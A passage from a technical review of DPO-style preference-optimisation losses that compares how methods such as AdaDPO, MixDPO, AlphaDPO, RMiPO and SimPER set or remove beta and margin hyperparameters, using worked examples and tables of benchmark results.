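Unlike beta-DPO, epsilon-DPO can shift beta permanently. Each decision changes it by only about 1%, but the changes compound. If pairs that lower beta outnumbered pairs that raise it by 10% of every batch, beta would fall by more than a third over 470 updates.

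The main experiments started from a beta of 0.01, the best value for DPO in the SimPO search, and combined four learning rates with three values of epsilon. These 12 runs equal the number in DPO's original search, but they also rely on that search for the starting beta. Epsilon-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on Llama-3-Instruct and 35.6% on Mistral-Instruct, compared with 40.3% and 26.8% for DPO.

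Lee and colleagues took those DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of retraining the baseline. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) searched a wider range of beta in a nearly identical setup on Llama-3-Instruct and got 46.4% from ordinary DPO. Its starting model scored 2.5 points higher than the one in the SimPO evaluation, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a better-tuned DPO could probably close much of the gap.

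Lee and colleagues give sensitivity less attention. They plot how epsilon affects progress within a run and find that larger values speed up both divergence and improvement but do worse early on. They also trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's HH data from four starting betas between 0.01 and 0.5. The best epsilon-DPO model beat the best DPO model, but they present the results as a trade-off between KL and win rate and don't measure how much a poor starting beta hurts performance.

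The method needs no extra passes through either model, but it does need the reference model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every token. Ordinary DPO can compute two reference log-probabilities per pair in advance and then remove the reference model from memory. Doing the same with this method is much harder because it would require storing the full logits.

### AdaDPO: a separate beta for the chosen answer

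Chen and colleagues keep the usual beta on the rejected answer and rescale it on the chosen one. They start from a feature of the DPO gradient. If the policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 10% and the rejected one 2%, the loss is five times as steep with respect to the rejected answer's probability. They argue that DPO therefore learns mainly to avoid bad answers. To equalise the two slopes, they set

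beta for chosen = beta × [policy(chosen) / ref(chosen)] / [policy(rejected) / ref(rejected)]

and treat the result as a constant when computing the gradient.

The fraction equals exp(Delta), which is about 66 million for the worked pair. The version in the main experiments therefore uses the average change per token and limits the multiplier to at most 2. For the worked pair, the multiplier is exp(10/100 + 8/80) = 1.22. At a beta of 0.1, the loss is

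−log sigmoid(0.122 × 10 + 0.1 × 8) = 0.124

compared with 0.153 for DPO, and the push on the chosen answer's log-probability is 22% stronger than the push on the rejected one's.

Whether DPO has an imbalance to correct depends on the scale used to measure the gradients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are already equal. Giving the chosen answer more weight may be better justified as a way to reduce likelihood displacement, since it helps stop that answer's probability from falling. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work.

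The change also breaks the DPO derivation, because the term beta × log Z no longer cancels when the two answers have different betas. *Se-DPO* (2026), which varies beta from token to token, has a similar problem.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both methods, using every combination of four learning rates and four betas from 0.005 to 0.1, then scored all 32 models on AlpacaEval 2.

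| Measure | AdaDPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best length-controlled win rate | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Best raw win rate | 46.1% | 44.5% |
| Configurations with the higher length-controlled win rate | 13 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Configurations with the higher raw win rate | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The lead of 1.9 points in the best scores is weak evidence because it is about the size of the standard error. The count of wins over the whole grid is more informative. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 13 or more wins would happen about 1% of the time. The comparisons share the same prompts, data and judge, so the evidence is weaker than that, but it doesn't depend on one lucky run. The raw win rates show no clear advantage, since nine or more wins would happen by chance about 40% of the time. AdaDPO also produced shorter answers in 12 of the 16 configurations, and its benefit may be mostly in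 length. On Arena-Hard, DPO's best model scored slightly higher, 42.9% against 41.5%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that balanced gradients matter more than careful tuning of beta, but the counts don't show this, because a method can win at most settings without being less sensitive to them. It could score two points higher everywhere and still need just as much tuning. Comparing each method's median and worst scores would be a better test.

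A separate experiment at beta 0.01 suggests that tuning still matters. It varied the limit on the multiplier and kept the better of two learning rates for each limit.

| Limit | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.7% |
| 2 | 44.2% |
| 2.5 | 40.5% |
| 5 | 38.4% |
| 10 | 34.9% |

The best result here is four points below the best in the full grid. Performance drops by 3.7 points between limits of 2 and 2.5, although Chen and colleagues call it robust between 1.5 and 2.5. The limit is therefore another setting to tune. The method adds only a few lines of code and no extra passes through the models. Chen and colleagues tested it on one model and one dataset.

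### MixDPO: a distribution of betas

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from the link between beta and the consistency of labellers' choices. Because people differ in this respect, no single value fits everyone, so the method replaces beta with a probability distribution and averages the model's prediction over it:

MixDPO loss = −log(average of sigmoid(beta × Delta) over the distribution of beta)

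Suppose half the labellers have a beta of 0.01 and half have 0.19, for an average of 0.1. The table compares this mixture with a fixed beta of 0.1 for the worked pair and for a pair that has moved equally far in the wrong direction.

| Delta | Predicted probability of the label, fixed | Same, mixture | Size of slope, fixed | Same, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.0142 | 0.0055 |
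| −18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.0858 | 0.0171 |

The mixture gives the pair that has moved the wrong way about three times the weight of the other pair, instead of six times, because its label might have come from someone who chooses almost at random. This should make training less vulnerable to mislabelled pairs.

MixDPO learns the distribution of beta along with the policy. One version uses a log-normal distribution and draws 16 values for each update, which makes training about 2% slower. The other uses a gamma distribution, whose average can be computed from a series, and takes about 10% longer. The user chooses the type of distribution, two starting values for it, and a separate learning rate.

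Training may not be able to recover how much people differ. The method fits one distribution to the whole dataset, without information about who labelled which pair. As with DPO, doubling every beta and halving every Delta also leaves the loss unchanged. Imai and colleagues found that the learned variance of beta fell faster on Anthropic's HH data than on two datasets with more varied labellers, and took this as a sign that HH preferences are more uniform. But the mean of beta also ended lower on HH, and a distribution with a lower mean usually has a lower variance too.

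The evaluation compared the trained models with their SFT starting points on 425 test prompts per dataset. PRISM and Community Alignment have more varied labellers than the other datasets.

| Dataset | Model | DPO, beta 0.1 | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
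| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version of MixDPO was at least as good as DPO in every comparison, though most of its gains on Llama were within the sampling error of about 2.4 points. The gamma version gained 11 points on PRISM with Pythia but lost 11 and 17 points on HH. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that MixDPO helps subgroups without harming overall performance.

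DPO ran only at a beta of 0.1, whereas MixDPO could change its average beta during training. Some of MixDPO's gain may come from a better average, and a short sweep over DPO's beta would have shown whether it does. Imai and colleagues tried three learning rates for the distribution of beta but did not test how much its starting mean matters.

### What is left to tune

All four methods add at least one setting and still need a starting value for beta.

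| Method | Added settings | Extra compute | Evidence on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-DPO | alpha, share of pairs kept, speed of the running averages | almost none | sweeps over alpha and the share kept |
| epsilon-DPO | epsilon | no extra passes, but full reference logits | training curves for epsilon, four starting betas on one dataset |
| AdaDPO | limit on the multiplier | almost none | all 16 configurations against DPO, seven limits |
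| MixDPO | type of distribution, two starting values, its learning rate | 2% or 10% | three learning rates for the distribution |

A useful test would start each method from a beta ten times too high or too low and measure how much of the lost performance it recovers. Beta-DPO's rule can't recover much, because its average beta stays at its starting value. Epsilon-DPO and MixDPO could move to a better value, but their published results don't show whether they do. AdaDPO's grid, which covers a twentyfold range of beta, comes closest to such a test.

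Someone with a limited budget should therefore tune DPO's beta and learning rate first. They can then try AdaDPO or epsilon-DPO with a few more runs, starting from the best one or two configurations.

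## Computing the margin for each pair

SimPO gives every pair the same gamma, and xi-DPO gives every pair the same xi. Several methods instead compute a separate margin for each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(reward difference − margin for this pair)

The reward difference is beta times Delta in methods built on DPO, and beta times the gap in average log-probability in those built on SimPO. DPO's hidden margin also varies from pair to pair, but it comes from the reference model, whose log-probabilities are a poor measure of answer quality. Wu and colleagues plotted the reference model's log-probability gap over a training run and found that it fluctuated randomly.

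The methods differ on whether a clearly different pair should get a larger or smaller margin. A larger margin makes sense if clear pairs have the most reliable labels, since the label on an ambiguous pair may be little better than random. But if the policy has already learned the clear pairs, it makes sense to give them a smaller margin so that the rest of training goes to the difficult ones.

The table compares the two rules on an ambiguous pair, with a reward difference of 0.4 (the pair from the SimPO worked example, with beta at 2), and a clear pair, with a difference of 2. The weight is the sigmoid factor in the gradient.

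| Rule | Margin, ambiguous pair | Margin, clear pair | Weight, ambiguous pair | Weight, clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Larger for clear pairs | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Smaller for clear pairs | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The ambiguous pair has more influence under every rule. Its weight is 1.6 times the clear pair's under the second rule and 3.7 times under the third.

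Part of the disagreement is about what "clear" means. Some methods call a pair clear when an outside measure of quality gives its two answers very different scores, though the policy may still rank such a pair wrongly. Others use the policy's own probabilities, and a pair that is clear by that measure is usually one the policy has already learned.

### Offsets from graded scores

An early version of the idea used outside scores. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtracted a margin, which they call an offset, inside the DPO loss:

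offset = alpha × f(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here f is an increasing function, normally the logarithm, and alpha sets the strength. With alpha at 0, the loss is ordinary DPO.

To justify the offset, they add random noise to each answer's reward. With a suitable noise distribution, the Bradley-Terry probability is the chance that the chosen answer's noisy reward is higher than the rejected one's. Subtracting the offset inside the sigmoid gives the chance that it is higher by at least the offset.

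Because of the logarithm, the offset doesn't behave as described. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier scored film reviews from 0 to 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by less than 0.5, so their offset was below −0.69, which made the pair easier to satisfy than in DPO. Reviews with opposite sentiments differed by at least 1 and got an offset between 0 and 0.69. For the worked pair at beta 0.1, a score difference of 0.1 would reduce the loss from 0.153 to 0.016, and a difference of 2 would raise it to 0.29. Much of the method's effect may therefore come from relaxing the target for pairs with nearly equal scores.

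Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews at 14 values of beta, sampling twice from each model. They looked for the models with the best trade-offs between sentiment and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all of these models used an offset, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did. Comparing the methods across many values of beta is better than comparing them at one, because each method can be judged at the values where it works best.

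On a toxicity task with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version almost halved it. The advantage shrank at 10,000 pairs. Results on Reddit summaries were weaker. In direct comparisons at five sampling temperatures, offset DPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so the sampling error was about 5 points.

The method needs graded scores, which many preference datasets lack. The results also depend on the choice of f. The sentiment models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 when f was the logarithm, but needed a KL of about 1 with unscaled differences.

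### AlphaDPO and gamma-PO

AlphaDPO needs no outside scores. Wu and colleagues start from the SimPO loss and use this margin:

margin = gamma + alpha × M*

M is beta × Delta, and M* is M after subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Pairs on which the policy has moved further than average in the right direction get a larger margin. If Delta had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, the worked pair's M* would be 1. With gamma at 0.6 and alpha at 0.2, the settings for Llama-3-Instruct, its margin would be 0.8. A pair with a Delta of −6 would get a margin of 0.2.

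Training treats the margin as a constant, because otherwise the policy could also lower the loss by shrinking Delta, which would also shrink the target. The table shows how removing parts of the method affected the length-controlled win rate.

| Version | Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaDPO | 58.7% | 32.3% |
| Fixed margin (SimPO) | 55.6% | 30.2% |
| M not normalised | 56.5% | 32.1% |
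| Gamma at 0 | 51.2% | 31.9% |
| Margin not treated as a constant | 2.7% | 27.2% |

Setting gamma to zero on the Llama model lowered the score to well below SimPO's, so the adaptive term can't replace gamma there. Wu and colleagues describe SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every token the same probability, and relate gamma to that model. But a uniform model gives every answer the same average log-probability, so its margin is zero with length normalisation, and the theory gives no value for gamma.

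In another of their experiments, one variant added a multiple of the reference model's gap to gamma, and another subtracted it. Both scored 56.3% on the Llama model, but on Mistral the variant that subtracted it scored roughly four points higher. The equal scores suggest that the direction of the margin mattered little on Llama, at least for this weak signal.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* presents gamma-PO, which can use either DPO's or SimPO's reward difference. For each batch, it looks for the margins that minimise

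average of −log sigmoid(reward difference − margin) + tau × unevenness

The unevenness of the margins is the KL divergence between their shares of the total and a uniform distribution. The setting tau, which is unrelated to the tau in IPO, controls how far the margins can spread around a base value, gamma_0.

This rule gives clear pairs larger margins because raising their margins adds less to the loss. For the two pairs in the first table, with both margins at 1, a small increase in margin adds 0.65 times its size to the ambiguous pair's loss and 0.27 times to the clear pair's. If the total margin is fixed, moving some of it from the ambiguous pair to the clear pair therefore lowers the average loss.

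The researchers also interpret the rule as label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with some small probability. They derive an approximate formula for that probability and conclude that ambiguous pairs get more smoothing. The formula doesn't support this for pairs the policy ranks correctly. For the worked pair in SimPO, lowering the margin from 1 to 0.9 gives an error probability of −11%, which is impossible. The approximation also requires the change in margin to be much smaller than the reward difference, so it is least reliable on ambiguous pairs. A simpler, sufficient explanation is that a lower margin reduces a pair's gradient, which limits the harm if its label is wrong.

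Adding gamma-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.1% to 39.0%, but the raw win rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. On Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct improved from 20.7% to 22.9%.

### Dividing by a prompt's uncertainty

Preference labels may also be noisier on some prompts than on others, for example when the request is unclear. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, September 2026) combines graded labels with an estimate of this noise. It uses NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, where annotators grade each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). The margin is tau × k, where k is the grade and tau is a margin coefficient, so stronger preferences get larger margins. A small network also predicts a scale q between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt.

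The paper has two rules, which differ in where q enters:

advantage-only score = beta × Delta / q − tau × k

whole-residual score = (beta × Delta − tau × k) / q

The loss is −log sigmoid(score). With beta at 0.05, the worked pair's reward difference is 0.9. For a slight preference with tau at 1, the advantage-only and whole-residual rules both give a score of −0.1 when q is 1. When q is 2, the advantage-only score is −0.55, because the reward difference must exceed 2 instead of 1 for the score to be positive. The whole-residual score is −0.05. Its threshold is still 1, but the loss changes less with the policy's distance from that threshold. The whole-residual rule seems closer to the aim, since uncertain prompts should probably not have stricter targets.

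Estimating q is difficult because all but one of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data have only a single distinct pair of answers. One comparison isn't enough to tell whether a small margin comes from similar answers or from a noisy prompt, so the network has to learn from patterns across prompts. Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They then use each pilot to compute reward differences for the group it wasn't trained on. They don't claim that q measures labellers' noise, since it may also reflect the pilots' errors.

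### RMiPO and mutual information

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RMiPO, which gives clear pairs a smaller margin. RMiPO keeps SimPO's loss and needs no reference model or outside scores.

They object to using the policy's log-probabilities directly as the signal. An answer can be probable because it fits the prompt or because it is generic: "That's a great question" is likely after almost anything. RMiPO therefore uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the prompt raises an answer's log-probability:

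PMI = log-probability of the answer with the prompt − log-probability of the answer without it

signal = PMI of chosen − PMI of rejected

The margin is

margin = gamma_min + (gamma_max − gamma_min) × exp(−max(0, signal))

with gamma_min at 0.3, gamma_max at 1.6 and beta at 2. If the chosen answer's PMI is no higher than the rejected one's, the pair gets the full 1.6. As the signal grows, the margin falls towards 0.3.

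The worked pair has log-probabilities of −90 and −88 with the prompt. Suppose they are −120 and −116 without it. The PMIs are then 30 and 28, the signal is 2, and

margin = 0.3 + 1.3 × exp(−2) = 0.48

SimPO's reward difference for this pair is 0.4, so the loss is 0.73, compared with 1.04 at a fixed gamma of 1.

This rule could make mislabelled pairs more harmful. If a labeller chose the less relevant answer, the signal will often be negative, which gives the pair the largest margin. Liao and colleagues want strong pressure on pairs with a negative signal because they assume the policy is wrong, whereas gamma-PO assumes that a pair the policy can't separate may have a bad label.

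The margins under the trained policies clustered around 0.4 for Mistral-Instruct and 1.4 for Llama-3-Instruct, close to SimPO's best fixed values of 0.3 and 1.4. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that the rule produces a suitable margin by itself, but they computed these margins only after training. The Llama result is also puzzling, because a margin of 1.4 requires a signal of about 0.17, and PMI differences summed over whole answers should rarely be so small. The code may average over tokens, although the paper describes a sum.

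### Does gamma matter more than beta?

Liao and colleagues adapt only gamma because they think it largely determines the optimum. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so they divide out the beta in front of it and conclude that beta only rescales the gradient. But in SimPO, as in DPO, beta also appears inside the sigmoid, where it can't be divided out.

The earlier example of a pair on which 75% of labellers agree shows the difference. With SimPO's loss, the gap stops changing when

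0.75 × sigmoid(gamma − beta × gap) = 0.25 × sigmoid(gamma + beta × gap)

The solutions are below.

| Beta | Final gap at gamma 0 | Final gap at gamma 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Raising gamma from 0 to 1 increases the gap by about 60%, while raising beta from 2 to 10 cuts it to a fifth of its previous size. When each pair has only one label, there is usually no finite optimum for gamma or beta to determine.

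Beta also mattered in their own experiments. When they trained Mistral-Base with DPO, every beta except 0.01 lowered the MT-Bench score substantially, sometimes to below the SFT model's. They list as a limitation that RMiPO needs beta to be in a reasonable range. They expect it to tolerate a poor beta better than a fixed margin does, but report no sweep over beta to show this.

### How much the adaptive rule adds

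The next table gives length-controlled win rates from Liao and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval 2. SimPER has no beta, margin or SFT weight.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| beta-DPO | 15.7% | 23.6% | 23.5% | 43.4% |
| epsilon-DPO | 22.0% | 35.6% | 26.0% | 46.4% |
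| AlphaDPO | 21.0% | 32.3% | 24.6% | 46.6% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

RMiPO and SimPER are practically tied, never more than 0.6 points apart. RMiPO beats SimPO by 0.8 to 6.0 points.

Many of the baseline scores probably come from earlier papers, although Liao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline. The DPO and SimPO rows match the SimPO paper to the decimal, and the AlphaDPO and epsilon-DPO scores on the two Instruct models match those methods' own papers. The starting points also differed, with Llama-3-Instruct scoring 24.0% before training in the AlphaDPO experiments and 26.0% in those of Liao and colleagues.

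A test of RMiPO's bounds suggests that the adaptive margin explains only a small part of the lead over SimPO.

| Gamma_min and gamma_max | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 38.5% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 and 1.6 | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| 0.5 and 1.4 | 37.4% | 48.3% |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 36.9% | 47.5% |
| SimPO, for comparison | 32.1% | 44.7% |

With bounds of 1.0 and 1.2, the margin is almost constant, so the method is nearly SimPO with gamma around 1.1. It beats the SimPO scores by 4.8 and 2.8 points, which is most of the full method's lead on both models. Those points probably come from differences in code, training or evaluation. Widening the bounds to 0.3 and 1.6 adds only 1.2 and 1.6 points. The settings rank in the same order on both models, which suggests a small real benefit from varying the margin. The widest bounds tested did best, so the best range may be wider still.

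### Training time

Liao and colleagues also timed the methods on four A800 GPUs.

| Method | Hours per run |
|---|---|
| SimPO | 6.17 |
| RMiPO | 6.75 |
| SimPER | 6.92 |
| DPO, beta-DPO and epsilon-DPO | nearly 8 |
| AlphaDPO | about 10 |

RMiPO also computes each answer's probability without the prompt, yet it took only 9% longer than SimPO. Its claimed saving of more than 15% is relative to DPO and its variants, which must also run a reference model. The reference model also raises peak memory use from 62% to 82%. The timings may be rough, since SimPER took longer than RMiPO despite having a simpler loss.

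A shorter search would save far more time. At these speeds, SimPO's original 48-run grid would take 296 hours, while RMiPO with four learning rates would take 27 hours, assuming RMiPO's fixed beta and bounds suit the new model. The bounds are the lowest and highest gammas in SimPO's grid, so RMiPO already uses the earlier search.

### A comparison on a small model

Khorasani and colleagues trained most of their baselines themselves under similar conditions. On HelpSteer2, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with each method and used a reward model to compare each resulting model's answers to 224 prompts with those of a DPO model. The table also includes their larger tests on HelpSteer3, which used 800 prompts each.

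| Method | Wins against DPO, 1B, HelpSteer2 (95% interval) | 1B, HelpSteer3 | 8B, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an offset | 49.3% (42.6 to 55.8) | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| gamma-PO on DPO | 55.8% (49.3 to 62.3) | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| beta-DPO | 57.6% (51.3 to 63.8) | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| SimPO | 63.0% (56.7 to 69.2) | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Advantage-only | 56.0% (49.6 to 62.5) | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | 60.3% (54.0 to 66.5) | 55.9% | 55.8% |
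| Whole-residual, length-normalised | 64.7% (58.5 to 71.0) | 61.5% | 65.3% |

On HelpSteer2, the best method is less than two points ahead of SimPO, which uses one fixed margin. The intervals are about 13 points wide and reflect only the variation from the choice of prompts. They don't include variation between training runs, because each method was trained with one seed.

The gamma-PO results suggest how large that variation can be. With gamma_0 at 0.02 and tau at 10, as here, its margins can differ by only about 0.00004, so the loss is almost exactly DPO's. On HelpSteer3, this near-copy of DPO still beat the 1B DPO model 54.6% of the time, with an interval that excludes 50%. On another 400 prompts, it won 47.3%. Differences of about five points may therefore mean very little. These comparisons also don't test gamma-PO with margins that vary meaningfully.

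The length-normalised version has stronger support on the 8B model. In a direct comparison, it beat a copy with q fixed at 1 by 57.7% to 42.3%. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the scores were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with q fixed and 16.4% for DPO. These results also come from a single seed.

The pilots greatly increase the amount of training. On HelpSteer2, each of the five pilots took 150 updates and the final model took 104, for a total of 854. That many updates would be enough for eight DPO runs, but Khorasani and colleagues ran DPO only at a beta of 0.05.

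### Settings that remain

Computing the margin from the pair still leaves several values to choose, in addition to the learning rate.

| Method | Margin for clear pairs | Settings | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with an offset | larger | beta, alpha, the function f | graded scores |
| AlphaDPO | larger | beta, gamma, alpha | reference model |
| gamma-PO | larger | beta, gamma_0, tau | reference model if built on DPO |
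| Uncertainty-normalised margins | larger | beta, tau, limits on q and a penalty on its spread | graded labels, five pilots |
| RMiPO | smaller | beta, gamma_min, gamma_max | answers scored without their prompts |

AlphaDPO makes the search longer. Its published grid has 24 combinations of beta, gamma and alpha, or 96 runs with four learning rates, twice as many as SimPO's original grid. Wu and colleagues suggest defaults of 10 for beta and 0.05 for alpha, but say that gamma needs more careful tuning. Their final settings use both defaults for only one of four models. The final gammas range from 0.15 to 0.6, and none is in the published grid.

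RMiPO has as many settings as AlphaDPO, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, so it saves tuning runs only if the same three values work everywhere. They used those values on four models from two families, all of which SimPO's developers had already tuned on closely related data.

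## Losses without beta, margin or SFT weight

RMiPO replaces a tuned margin with a formula that contains three fixed numbers. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, went further and proposed a loss with no numbers to choose. It is based on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. SimPER subtracts the chosen answer's inverse perplexity from the rejected one's:

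SimPER loss = exp(average log-probability of rejected) − exp(average log-probability of chosen)

For the worked pair, the loss is exp(−1.1) − exp(−0.9) = 0.333 − 0.407 = −0.074. Both answers had an average log-probability of −1 per token before training, so the loss started at zero. It can't fall below −1.

### The gradient

An answer's push is the size of the loss's slope with respect to that answer's average log-probability. The derivative of exp(a) is exp(a), so each answer's push equals its inverse perplexity. In SimPO, the two answers always get the same push. The table compares the two losses, with SimPO at beta 2 and gamma 1. AdamW largely cancels the overall scale of a loss, so the absolute sizes of the pushes matter less than how they change from row to row.

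| Average log-probability, chosen | Same, rejected | SimPER push on chosen | SimPER push on rejected | SimPO push on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| −0.9 | −3.0 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| −3.0 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.99 |

In the second row, the rejected answer is already unlikely. SimPER nearly stops lowering its probability but keeps raising the chosen answer's probability, much as SFT would. SimPO nearly stops training on the pair.

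Xiao and colleagues explain the benefit a little differently, but their explanation contains two errors. They conclude that the rejected answer's part of the DPO gradient grows without limit as that answer's probability approaches zero, because the part is divided by the probability. However, the gradient of a probability also contains that probability as a factor, so the two cancel. They also describe SimPER's ratio between the two gradients as constant, when it shrinks as the rejected answer becomes less likely, and this shrinking protects the chosen answer.

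The earlier calculation for likelihood displacement shows how much protection it gives. Let C and R now be the gradients of the two average log-probabilities. Under SimPO, a small step makes the chosen answer less likely when C·R is larger than C·C. Under SimPER, this happens when

C·R > exp(gap in average log-probability) × C·C

The factor is 1.22 for the worked pair and 8.2 for the second row, so the two gradients would have to overlap much more before the chosen answer became less likely. In the third row, where the policy ranks the pair wrongly, the factor is 0.12. So SimPER protects the chosen answer well once the policy has learned a pair, but less well than SimPO before that. About half the pairs in the datasets that Fan and colleagues measured start out ranked wrongly, though mostly by a small amount.

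In training runs on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, SimPER still lowered the likelihood of the chosen answers, but by less than SimPO did at any setting tried. It also widened the likelihood gap between chosen and rejected answers more than SimPO did. On held-out text, SimPER's perplexity distribution peaked at a value about 1 lower than SimPO's for Mistral-Base and about 2 lower for Llama-3-Base.

### The link to total variation distance

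Xiao and colleagues also argue that SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance between the policy and the distribution of chosen answers. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. SFT instead minimises a KL divergence, which heavily penalises a policy for giving almost no probability to any answer in the data. Xiao and colleagues expect SimPER to be mode-seeking, meaning that it ignores rare answers and concentrates on the most typical good ones.

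The argument starts from a single chosen answer. The total variation distance between a policy and a distribution that always gives that answer is 1 minus the policy's probability for it. Averaging over the dataset gives an upper bound:

distance to the distribution of chosen answers ≤ 1 − average probability of the chosen answers

Raising the chosen answers' probabilities lowers this bound, but minimising the bound doesn't always minimise the distance. Suppose 60% of the chosen answers to a prompt are a and 40% are b. A policy that matches these proportions has a distance of 0 and a bound of 0.48. Always giving a reduces the bound to 0.4 but increases the distance to 0.4. In this example, minimising the bound causes mode-seeking behaviour, which moves the policy away from the distribution it is supposed to match.

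The proof also leaves out length normalisation and the rejected answer, although SimPER would not be a preference method without a rejected answer. Without normalisation, the worked pair's chosen answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so its gradient would be practically zero. When Xiao and colleagues trained SimPER without normalisation, it scored lower on most benchmarks, including GSM8K, where Llama-3-Base scored 44.3% instead of 51.0%. The theory therefore describes an impractical loss, and the gradient better explains why SimPER might work.

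### Results on five models

The experiments covered Pythia-2.8B and the Base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The four larger models used the same kinds of data as the SimPO experiments. The table gives SimPER's lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and the accuracy of several methods on GSM8K.

| Measure | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
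| Lead in length-controlled win rate, points | 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Lead in raw win rate, points | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, SimPER | 33.0% | 40.1% | 51.0% | 68.6% |
| GSM8K, SimPO | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% |
| GSM8K, DPO | 21.8% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| GSM8K, CPO | 33.1% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 67.4% |

As in the RMiPO comparison, the DPO and SimPO win rates exactly match those in the SimPO paper, so differences in code or evaluation could explain part of the lead.

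In mathematics, SimPER beat SimPO by 18 to 19 points on both Llama models, and CPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, came within about four points of SimPER on every model. This pattern fits the gradient analysis, since the SimPER and CPO losses both raise the probability of the chosen answer even after the rejected one has become unlikely. The Mistral-Instruct results are less reliable because DPO and SimPO have identical scores, to two decimals, on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

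SimPER had the best average rank of seven methods over ten benchmarks on all four models. When Pythia was trained on Anthropic's HH data, SimPER won about 60% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen answers, more than DPO, IPO or SimPO. Xiao and colleagues say on their conference poster that LG AI Research used SimPER for EXAONE Deep 32B, a reasoning model, but this doesn't show how well another loss would have worked.

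To show why removing hyperparameters matters, the SimPER paper varies SimPO's gamma on several models and scores the results on MT-Bench. The scores depended strongly on gamma, and SimPER did better across the models. MT-Bench is a weak choice for this test because it separates methods poorly. In the paper's main results, SimPER leads a tuned SimPO on that benchmark by at most 0.2 points out of 10. The test also compares many SimPO settings with a single SimPER result, so it doesn't measure how much SimPER's scores would vary with its remaining hyperparameters.

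### Settings that remain

SimPER's loss function has no hyperparameters, but training still requires a learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Xiao and colleagues took the batch size of 128 and the single epoch from the SimPO experiments and tried four learning rates for each method.

The saving is still large. Four runs at 16 GPU-hours each take 64 GPU-hours, compared with 768 for SimPO's original 48-run grid.

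The loss also fixes a number that could have been a setting. SimPER belongs to a family of losses with an exponent k:

loss = (1/k) × [exp(k × average log-probability of rejected) − exp(k × average log-probability of chosen)]

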